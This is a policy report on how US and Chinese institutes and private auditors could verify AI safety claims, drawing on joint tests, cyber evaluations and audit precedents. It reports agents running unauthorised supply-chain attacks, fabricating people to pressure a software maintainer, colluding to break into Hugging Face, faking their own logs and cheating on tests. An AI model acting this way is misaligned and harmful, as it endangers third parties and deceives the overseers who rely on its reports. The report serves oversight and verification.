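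In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains how to choose a test, make two evaluators' results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep logs. A Chinese institute could adopt much of it without joining the network.

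### What the joint tests measured

The network's institutes have run three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Who ran it | Models | Languages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, autumn 2024 | Led by the US, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Several | General knowledge, invented facts and multilingual ability |
| Safety rules, early 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain | Two open models | Ten | More than 6,000 translated prompts in five categories of harm |
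| AI agents, July 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore and Britain | Two tested as agents and two used as judges, in the fraud and leakage tests | Nine | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information; separate hacking tests |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the pilot a proof of concept. The United States helped lead the pilot but was not among the participants in either later exercise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the participants in the language test.

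*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent test. For the fraud and leakage part, the organisers assembled 158 tasks, mostly from public collections, and rewrote requests for advice as requests for action. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Mandarin. Singapore then ran the two agents with simulated tools, so that mistakes would not harm anyone. Human annotators and the two judge models marked each transcript as a pass or a fail.

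Some tasks had an obvious safe response, such as refusing to look for a fake passport. Others needed judgment, such as posting a batch of tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. The agent could pass by leaving the password out or asking the user what to do.

The organisers measured how often the human annotators disagreed with the judge models. That rate does not measure how often two institutes would disagree about the same transcript. It also hides some disagreements that would matter to a certifier. If a person thought an agent had partly carried out a fraud and a judge model thought it had finished, both marked a fail, so the organisers counted them as agreeing in the headline figure. The organisers also excluded transcripts that the annotators could not label, which were often the hardest. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request, which makes it less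 useful but not more dangerous.

Even modest disagreement between testers can change whether a model is certified. If two testers disagree on one task in ten, a model could score 95 per cent with the first and 85 per cent with the second. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, only the first would certify it.

The earlier exercises pointed to some of the causes. In the pilot, small differences in method changed the results, and in the language test the AI judge's reliability varied by language. For the agent exercise's hacking tests, Seah and colleagues also analysed the effects of prompt wording and of bugs in the test machines. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Washington and Beijing would need to settle these details before comparing scores, or an honest difference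 in method could look like cheating.

### Britain's tests of frontier models

AISI probably has the strongest public record of any government tester, especially on hacking. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

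AISI also ran the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a person an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI. Mythos Preview captured the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The newer version also completed an industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had failed to do.

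Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they are too few to rule that out. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A certifier would need many more attempts before stating that a model had passed a danger test.

AISI published results from its hardest simulation, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the simulated network, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra captured the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never captured it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours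 and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

These results have limits. A router error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, though the models still had no login credentials. No security staff were watching the network, and AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The tested models also lacked their usual safeguards. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections. A danger-test certificate would have to name the exact version and safeguards it covered.

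Zero Energy's builders spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try. At the median price, its 12 runs would have cost about $2,000. Designing simulations that remain difficult is the expensive part of testing, so a certifier would need permanent designers as well as people to run the tests.

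AISI also tests what models do without instructions to attack anyone. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that included software outside the scope of its task. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (inserting malicious code into software that other people use). Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and that GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack when new instructions specified exactly which systems were in scope.

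AISI considers the main limit on this result to be that the model may have known it was in a simulation, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. In an experiment AISI described in April, an agent inside a sandbox (a sealed test environment) identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its research schedule. In July AISI also reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Such findings make AISI a more credible tester, because a less careful institute would have missed the cheating and recorded higher scores.

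### When the tester causes the incident

In July 2026 AISI's tests led to attempted attacks on real people. To compare two simulated networks, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions in ten of those runs that went beyond what the testers had intended. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

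In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it.

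AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped from a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agents to treat the task as impossible by permitted means. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised by the lack of network restrictions but not at all by the result (Willison).

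The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has since begun tightening network controls and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It disclosed the incident publicly and planned a review by METR, a private evaluator. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day, so the problem is not specific to Britain.

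The same mistake by a certifier could start a diplomatic crisis. If an American model under test on a British government computer broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have good reason to suspect an intelligence operation, and the testers' explanation would sound like a cover story. An agreement should therefore require dangerous tests to run offline, as Zero Energy did, and give both governments a copy of the network logs that neither can alter.

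### Budgets and staff

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

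AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and has since reported more than 100 technical staff. The American centre, CAISI, has a budget of $10 million, which would cover ten engineers at $1 million each but leave nothing for computers. It also gets help from elsewhere in the government. In 2026, while Chris Fall was its director, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that evaluators from other agencies could take part.

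Fall resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman replaced him as acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In October the Trump administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A certifier needs people who stay long enough to learn how the other side works. The move to the White House would also put the centre's leaders closer to the politicians who would benefit from a favourable result.

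### Why Beijing would not see the institutes as neutral

Apart from the United States, the network includes Britain, Canada and France, which are in NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea, which have their own defence treaties with Washington. The EU is also a member, and most of its countries are in NATO. Kenya has been a "major non-NATO ally" since 2024, a status that brings military cooperation but no defence guarantee. Singapore hosts American forces. Each member may be honest, but the network includes no government friendly to Beijing that could check the others' work.

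AISI is also part of the British state. It describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry, so it answers to ministers. It built its harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. As TRT Haber notes, that centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which works closely with the US National Security Agency. These ties help AISI build realistic tests, but they would also be a Chinese security official's first objection.

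The American centre's ties are closer still. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and it convenes a taskforce of government experts on AI and national security. CAISI says the agreements also help the government understand the state of international AI competition. In September 2025 the centre published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance. The tests may have been sound, but a neutral certifier could not let a politician from one side announce its results that way.

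AISI and the American centre can test many Chinese models without Beijing's permission, because the weights are public. AISI reports that in July 2026 the two jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Chinese institutes cannot test those closed models in the same way without permission. Beijing would therefore learn more than Washington from an exchange of tests, which might make it more willing to join one.

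Unlike the network, the G20 includes China, so it may offer a way around the network's membership. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. One of his proposed principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries, and that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit in December.

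AISI has not overstated what testing can do. It wrote to Burnham in November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If AISI is right, a model could pass every agreed danger test and still be unsafe.

### China's counterpart

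The China AI Safety and Development Association presented itself to foreign governments in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. It mainly represents Chinese experts abroad and advises the government at home. It is not a ministry and has no testing staff of its own comparable in size to AISI's.

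The association's members have technical expertise. In July 2025 researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk assessment of Chinese and foreign models that covered hacking, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion and self-replication. The laboratory could supply a Chinese team for joint tests, perhaps with colleagues from the communications academy, which already tests commercial AI systems.

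It is harder to say who could commit the Chinese government to the results. The communications academy is under the industry ministry, Tsinghua is under the education ministry, and the Shanghai laboratory has the city's support. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates public AI services, is separate from all of them. A foreign partner might therefore sign an agreement with the association and then find that another office would not release the data.

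### If a company refuses

AISI tests models under voluntary arrangements. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI this way and has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If a company refused, AISI could say so publicly and test its released models, but it has no statutory power to demand an unreleased one. Burnham has so far asked companies to be transparent but has not proposed a penalty.

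The American centre also relies on agreements, most recently with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which stopped Anthropic from supplying two models to foreigners for eighteen days in June. There is no evidence that Commerce would use export controls to punish a company for refusing a test, but a developer would probably keep that power in mind.

The European Commission is an exception among the members because the EU's AI Act lets it demand information about general-purpose models on the European market, evaluate them and, since August 2026, fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can apply to both American and Chinese companies. They are weakest for models that developers use only internally, which the danger-test claim is meant to cover.

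The Chinese association has no power to compel anyone either, though a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse a request that a ministry supported. For a bilateral test, both governments would have to require companies to cooperate. Otherwise a company could withdraw just as its model became dangerous.

### Running the same test in both countries

The most promising use of the institutes does not require China to join the network. Chinese and Western institutes would run one agreed test and compare the results. American and British testers have already done something similar together, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. With a Chinese partner, it could work like this:

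1. The institutes agree on the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the rules for scoring.
2. Both test the same open models, such as Kimi K3 and an open American one, and investigate any difference in their scores.
3. Each institute tests its own country's best closed model before the developer puts it to internal use.
4. They exchange the scores, together with hashes of the full transcripts, so that neither can later rewrite its records.
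5. Each may ask the other to repeat a few randomly chosen tasks while observers watch.

Testing open models first would show whether the two teams can measure the same thing. If each team made 400 independent attempts at tasks that a model solves half the time, and their scores differed only by chance, the scores would be within about 7 percentage points of each other in 95 per cent of cases. A larger gap would suggest a difference in method, a mistake or dishonesty. Using open models would also keep each country's closed weights away from the other's officials, and it could build on the exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed in November.

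Hacking simulations are the best place to start because the institutes can build new ones for the purpose. Biological and chemical tests are much harder to share. AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends withholding sensitive details of such tests, since the questions themselves could help someone build a weapon. Even a hacking simulation would give the rival something to train its models on. The institutes would also have to work quickly, because a test that took a year to negotiate might be outdated by the time they ran it.

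The network's main weakness is in testing closed models. An institute could report honestly on open models, knowing that the other side can check its work, and still lie about closed ones. Its government could also give it a weaker model to test. Washington would therefore have to rely on a Chinese state body, and Beijing on an American or British one.

Suppose Washington thinks that a Chinese model has a 30 per cent chance of failing an honest test, and that the Chinese institute would report a pass truthfully but hide 80 per cent of failures. If the institute reports a pass, Washington should still put the chance of a hidden failure at about 26 per cent (0.24 ÷ 0.94). If observers reduced the share of hidden failures to 10 per cent, that chance would fall to about 4 per cent (0.03 ÷ 0.73).

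Almost all the reassurance therefore comes from the observers and from evidence, such as a cryptographic proof, that the developer is using the model the institute tested. American observers in a Chinese laboratory would raise the same fears of spying as any other American inspectors. Evaluators from Singapore, or from a private firm acceptable to both sides, could watch instead and confirm that each institute had followed the agreed procedure.

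## Private auditing and evaluation firms

A private firm could send observers into laboratories in both countries without waiting for a treaty, provided the developers and both governments agreed. The firms with relevant skills come from three trades.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete unaided. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive their developers. Irregular, founded in Israel, tests how well models can hack. These specialist evaluators know frontier models very well but have few staff.

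Accounting networks such as PwC, Deloitte, KPMG and EY have large offices in both countries and long experience with confidential records. In an ordinary audit they check that the assets on a company's books exist, and if a developer owns data centres, those assets will include chips. A certifier could compare the chips recorded there with the declared inventory.

Inspection companies such as SGS in Geneva, Bureau Veritas in Paris and UL Solutions in Illinois already certify products and visit factories in the United States and China. SGS has worked in China through a joint venture since 1991. Its inspectors could quickly learn to do the physical checks at a data centre, but testing AI models for dangerous capabilities would be well outside their usual work.

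### What evaluators have done at American laboratories

Apollo's work for Anthropic in 2025 came close to the danger-test claim. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived unusually often, and advised against using it even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice and said that the released version behaved much better, though it was not obliged to do either.

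The same year, Apollo helped OpenAI train its o3 model to break rules covertly less often. In their tests the rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the retrained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain some of the improvement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about how a model behaves in other settings.

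Irregular misconfigured some of its 2026 tests, and models from Meta and Google got into the systems of outside companies. Britain's government testers made a similar mistake, but a private firm has no foreign ministry to explain an accident to Beijing. A firm's contract with the developer can settle which of them pays for the damage, but the victim isn't a party to that contract. A firm may also lose customers by admitting an error, so a certifier's contract should require it to report any escape by a model to both governments within hours and to carry insurance for the damage.

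### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days over three visits.

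Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a "flag" as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

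The agents also learned to fake entries in their own records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some fakes, all of them small trials. If Chinese and Western institutes ran paired tests and exchanged hashes of the transcripts, the hashes would only protect against later changes. A transcript that the model had already falsified would still match its hash. A certifier would need logs from equipment that the model can't reach.

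OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. They estimate that the agents in this larger set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message-board activity. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

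They could not search OpenAI's systems or question the internal research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. Their agreement also excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR wanted investigations to go much further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes would work. This could take months.

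Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. The model made errors, and once described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they say they can't rule that out. Neither Washington nor Beijing should accept a certificate that depended on the inspected company's own model. A certifier would need a different model and its own computers to run it on.

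OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators say the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some judgment calls in the drafting. They stand by their findings and deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, which an evaluator that depends on invitations will face in every investigation.

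### Have the companies kept their promise to embed evaluators?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have started, but Anthropic's arrangement is closer to employee-level access.

The terms were in dispute for weeks. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

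Six METR employees have since started working inside Anthropic, which announced the arrangement on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, privileged legal correspondence or, usually, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

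Those terms might still cause trouble for the training-limit claim. Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, so it might want to redact the size of a run. A certifier that had seen the figure could avoid this problem by publishing only whether the run was under the limit.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. The team will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of firms but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI gives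 each evaluator only the resources it thinks the evaluation needs.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. That would make it hard to use employee interviews, which RAND's researchers consider the most readily available way to detect cheating. Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

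Reuters reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If they applied that rule to whole firms, no firm could inspect an American and a Chinese developer at the same time. METR avoids this problem at Anthropic by using a closed team, whose work even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see. A certifier could likewise use separate teams for American and Chinese sites, sharing only their methods and verdicts.

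### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage has an interest in the idea because he leads AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside audits of AI developers, but he and his colleagues are frank about what audits would miss.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
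|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks of testing and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of wider access, staff interviews and samples of training logs | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of continuous access to all models and records | Tampered monitors or chips, and collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
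| AAL-4 | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced visits and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Apollo's four months at OpenAI look most like AAL-2. METR's arrangement at Anthropic has some features of AAL-3, but an auditor at that level could examine the models' design.

Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-3 covers part of the training-limit claim: the auditor can see all major training runs, and compute accounting confirms that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold. A certifier would also have to check the disclosed runs against the limit. Brundage and colleagues add that a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. Washington and Beijing are both very sceptical. Brundage and colleagues think verification between the two countries may require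 AAL-4, which they call "treaty-grade". In January 2026 they judged AAL-4 infeasible, though possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The cost estimates for the upper levels look low. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing in six days. At that rate, a year of continuous analysis would cost about $24 million at list prices. A normal year should cost less, because the Hugging Face incident produced an unusually large amount of data, but an auditor looking for deliberate deception can't know in advance that the year will be normal.

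AAL-4 includes rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for computing power, which could expose a company's undeclared data centre. But a site run by an army or a ministry would have no company auditor.

### Contracts, the White House accord and state laws

At present, an evaluator's authority comes almost entirely from its contract with the developer. Reuters reports that some contracts forbid the evaluator to publish confidential information without the developer's consent. A certifier would need a contract that let it announce a failed test or a refusal of access, and that barred the developer from ending it in response.

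The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has six signatories, all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. They publicly pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would be embarrassed but not penalized.

Illinois and California have laws that deal with outside audits of AI developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes the largest developers publish how they use outside assessors, though it doesn't require them to hire any. A state can fine a company that breaks such a law, but it has no power over a laboratory in Shanghai. The US Constitution also bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. An audit under state law could give a certifier useful evidence about an American developer, but Beijing would have no right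 to see it.

### How American inspectors got to see Chinese audit papers

The United States has already compelled access to confidential files held by private firms in China. After the Enron scandal, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. The board needs the firms' working papers, which show how they reached their conclusions, to judge whether an audit was sound.

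China refused to let the board inspect them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), Chinese rules issued in 2009 limited access on national security grounds. A 2013 memorandum and a 2016 pilot inspection programme failed to resolve the dispute. The accounting firms faced conflicting demands from the two governments. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the networks' Chinese affiliates with withholding papers in 2012, they answered that Chinese secrecy law barred them from complying. Four of them paid $500,000 each to settle in 2015, but the board still had no regular access.

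In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, were at risk of a ban. The Congressional Research Service thinks the law probably prompted Beijing to negotiate, and Williams, the PCAOB's chair at the time, also credited the law in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*.

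The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022 but did not publish the text. Their separate descriptions emphasise different things:

| Subject | What the American side got | What the Chinese side kept |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | Any audit, without Chinese approval | A role in "assisting" each inspection |
| Papers | Complete files, with nothing blacked out | Delivery through the Chinese regulator |
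| Personal and other restricted data | The right to look | View-only procedures |
| Interviews | Anyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials taking part |
| Place | On-site work | Hong Kong, not the mainland |

The American terms come from the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) and from Gensler (2022), in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations*. China Daily (2022) reported that the papers would pass through the Chinese side, and Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) noted that Chinese officials would join the interviews. Both arrangements are compatible with the American terms, because an American inspector can still read a complete file if a Chinese official brings it. An official's presence would be more of a problem for AI, because an engineer is unlikely to admit to a hidden training run in front of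 one.

China also protected some companies by removing them from the system. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Beijing could similarly move sensitive AI work to a developer that an AI agreement didn't cover. The board's job was to protect American investors, who would no longer be buying the departing companies' shares on American exchanges, so it could tolerate the departures. An AI certifier could not, because the developer outside the agreement would be the main concern.

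From September 2022, more than 30 board staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They found serious deficiencies in seven. In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. SEC chair Gary Gensler said in a statement published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that China had complied with all four main terms, "at least in 2022". In November 2023 the board settled with three firms in China and Hong Kong (Gensler 2023, *Statement on PCAOB Enforcement Actions Regarding China-based Firms*), and Williams said that two of the cases came directly from the inspections.

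The agreement still works. In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai, on the mainland, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Washington is scrutinising the agreement again, and Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) calls continued full access the key to cooperation.

An AI agreement could copy the practice of inspecting auditors' work. A Chinese firm would audit Chinese developers, an American firm would audit American ones, and a neutral body would inspect samples of both firms' audit papers. Foreigners would see much less of each developer than if they audited it directly. Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, though for domestic use.

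Sampling of this kind finds common faults much more easily than rare ones. Suppose auditors had covered up fraud at ten of the 200 Chinese companies. Eight audits picked at random would have had only about a 34 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. The board improves its odds by aiming its inspections at risky audits, but a single forbidden training run would be rarer than fraud at ten companies in 200.

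The pressure that led to the audit agreement would be harder to copy. China agreed to American inspections because its companies wanted American investors' money, and access to American chips or customers might have a similar effect on AI developers. China Justice Observer's *China and US Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement* reports that the Chinese regulator stressed reciprocity, with terms equally binding on both sides, but in practice the dispute was about American access to Chinese firms. AI certification has to work in both directions, and the leading American developers sell little in China, so Beijing would need some other way to make them accept inspection. Its best leverage is probably its control over rare-earth exports.

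### The private inspectors in Iraq

Private firms have also inspected a hostile state on behalf of the UN. Under the Oil-for-Food programme, from 1996 to 2003, Iraq could sell oil despite sanctions if it spent most of the money on food, medicine and other approved purposes. The Dutch company Saybolt measured Iraq's oil exports. The British company Lloyd's Register checked imported goods until the Swiss company Cotecna replaced it in 1999. Suppliers got their money from a UN-controlled account only after the inspectors confirmed delivery.

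The same account paid the inspectors, out of a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue. Iraq therefore paid for its own inspection but could not choose the firms or withhold their fees, which is a better arrangement than most AI evaluators have.

The programme is nevertheless famous for corruption. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in 2005 that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks. Suppliers overcharged for goods and secretly returned part of the price. Inspectors at the border checked whether the goods had arrived, which they mostly had, but nobody there was responsible for checking whether prices were inflated. An AI certifier could fail the same way by correctly confirming that declared sites had kept to the training limit while the forbidden run took place elsewhere.

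The inquiry also found that a Saybolt inspector had taken more than $100,000 in bribes to let a tanker load extra oil. A false certificate would be worth far more to a developer than the extra oil was, so a certifier should never rely on one inspector's signature.

Cotecna caused a different embarrassment because it had employed the son of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan before it won its contract. The inquiry did not find that Annan had influenced the choice, but the connection gave the programme's critics plenty to attack.

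### Who pays the auditor, and who can threaten it

A firm that depends on fees from developers has a reason to keep them happy. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and it pays Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard that would disqualify Faculty.

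METR takes no fees for such assessments, but it accepted $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, which is within the estimated price range of a full AAL-1 audit. METR used the credits to analyse the evidence and made no profit from them. But relying on them meant that OpenAI could have slowed the investigation by being less generous, and the investigators say its decision to raise their usage limits was very helpful.

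Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits from AAL-3 upwards. The two governments could use the Iraqi method and charge every large developer a levy, paid into an account that a neutral trustee controls. Ten developers paying $10 million a year each would provide $100 million a year. The trustee should receive several years' money in advance, so that neither government could cut off the auditor's funding after an unwelcome finding.

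A separate account wouldn't protect a firm from its own government. Accenture does a lot of work for the US government, which could take that work away. Apollo's foreign staff could lose access to American models overnight if the Commerce Department repeated its June order against Anthropic. Irregular's Israeli origins might worry Beijing as much as American origins would.

The mainland Chinese firms in the international accounting networks are administratively separate from the parent organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service. A PwC certificate for a Chinese developer would therefore come from a Chinese firm that needs a licence from the Chinese state. In 2024 the Chinese authorities suspended PwC's mainland firm for six months and fined it 441 million yuan (about $62 million) over its audits of Evergrande, a property developer that had inflated its revenue. The punishment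 seems justified, but the authorities could use the same power against an honest auditor, and private auditors lack the immunity that an international organisation's staff can claim.

### Working in both countries

No private firm has publicly reported evaluating models inside frontier developers in both the United States and China. METR tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, but it did not need the company's cooperation because the models' weights were public. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has tested models from both countries without inside access to their developers.

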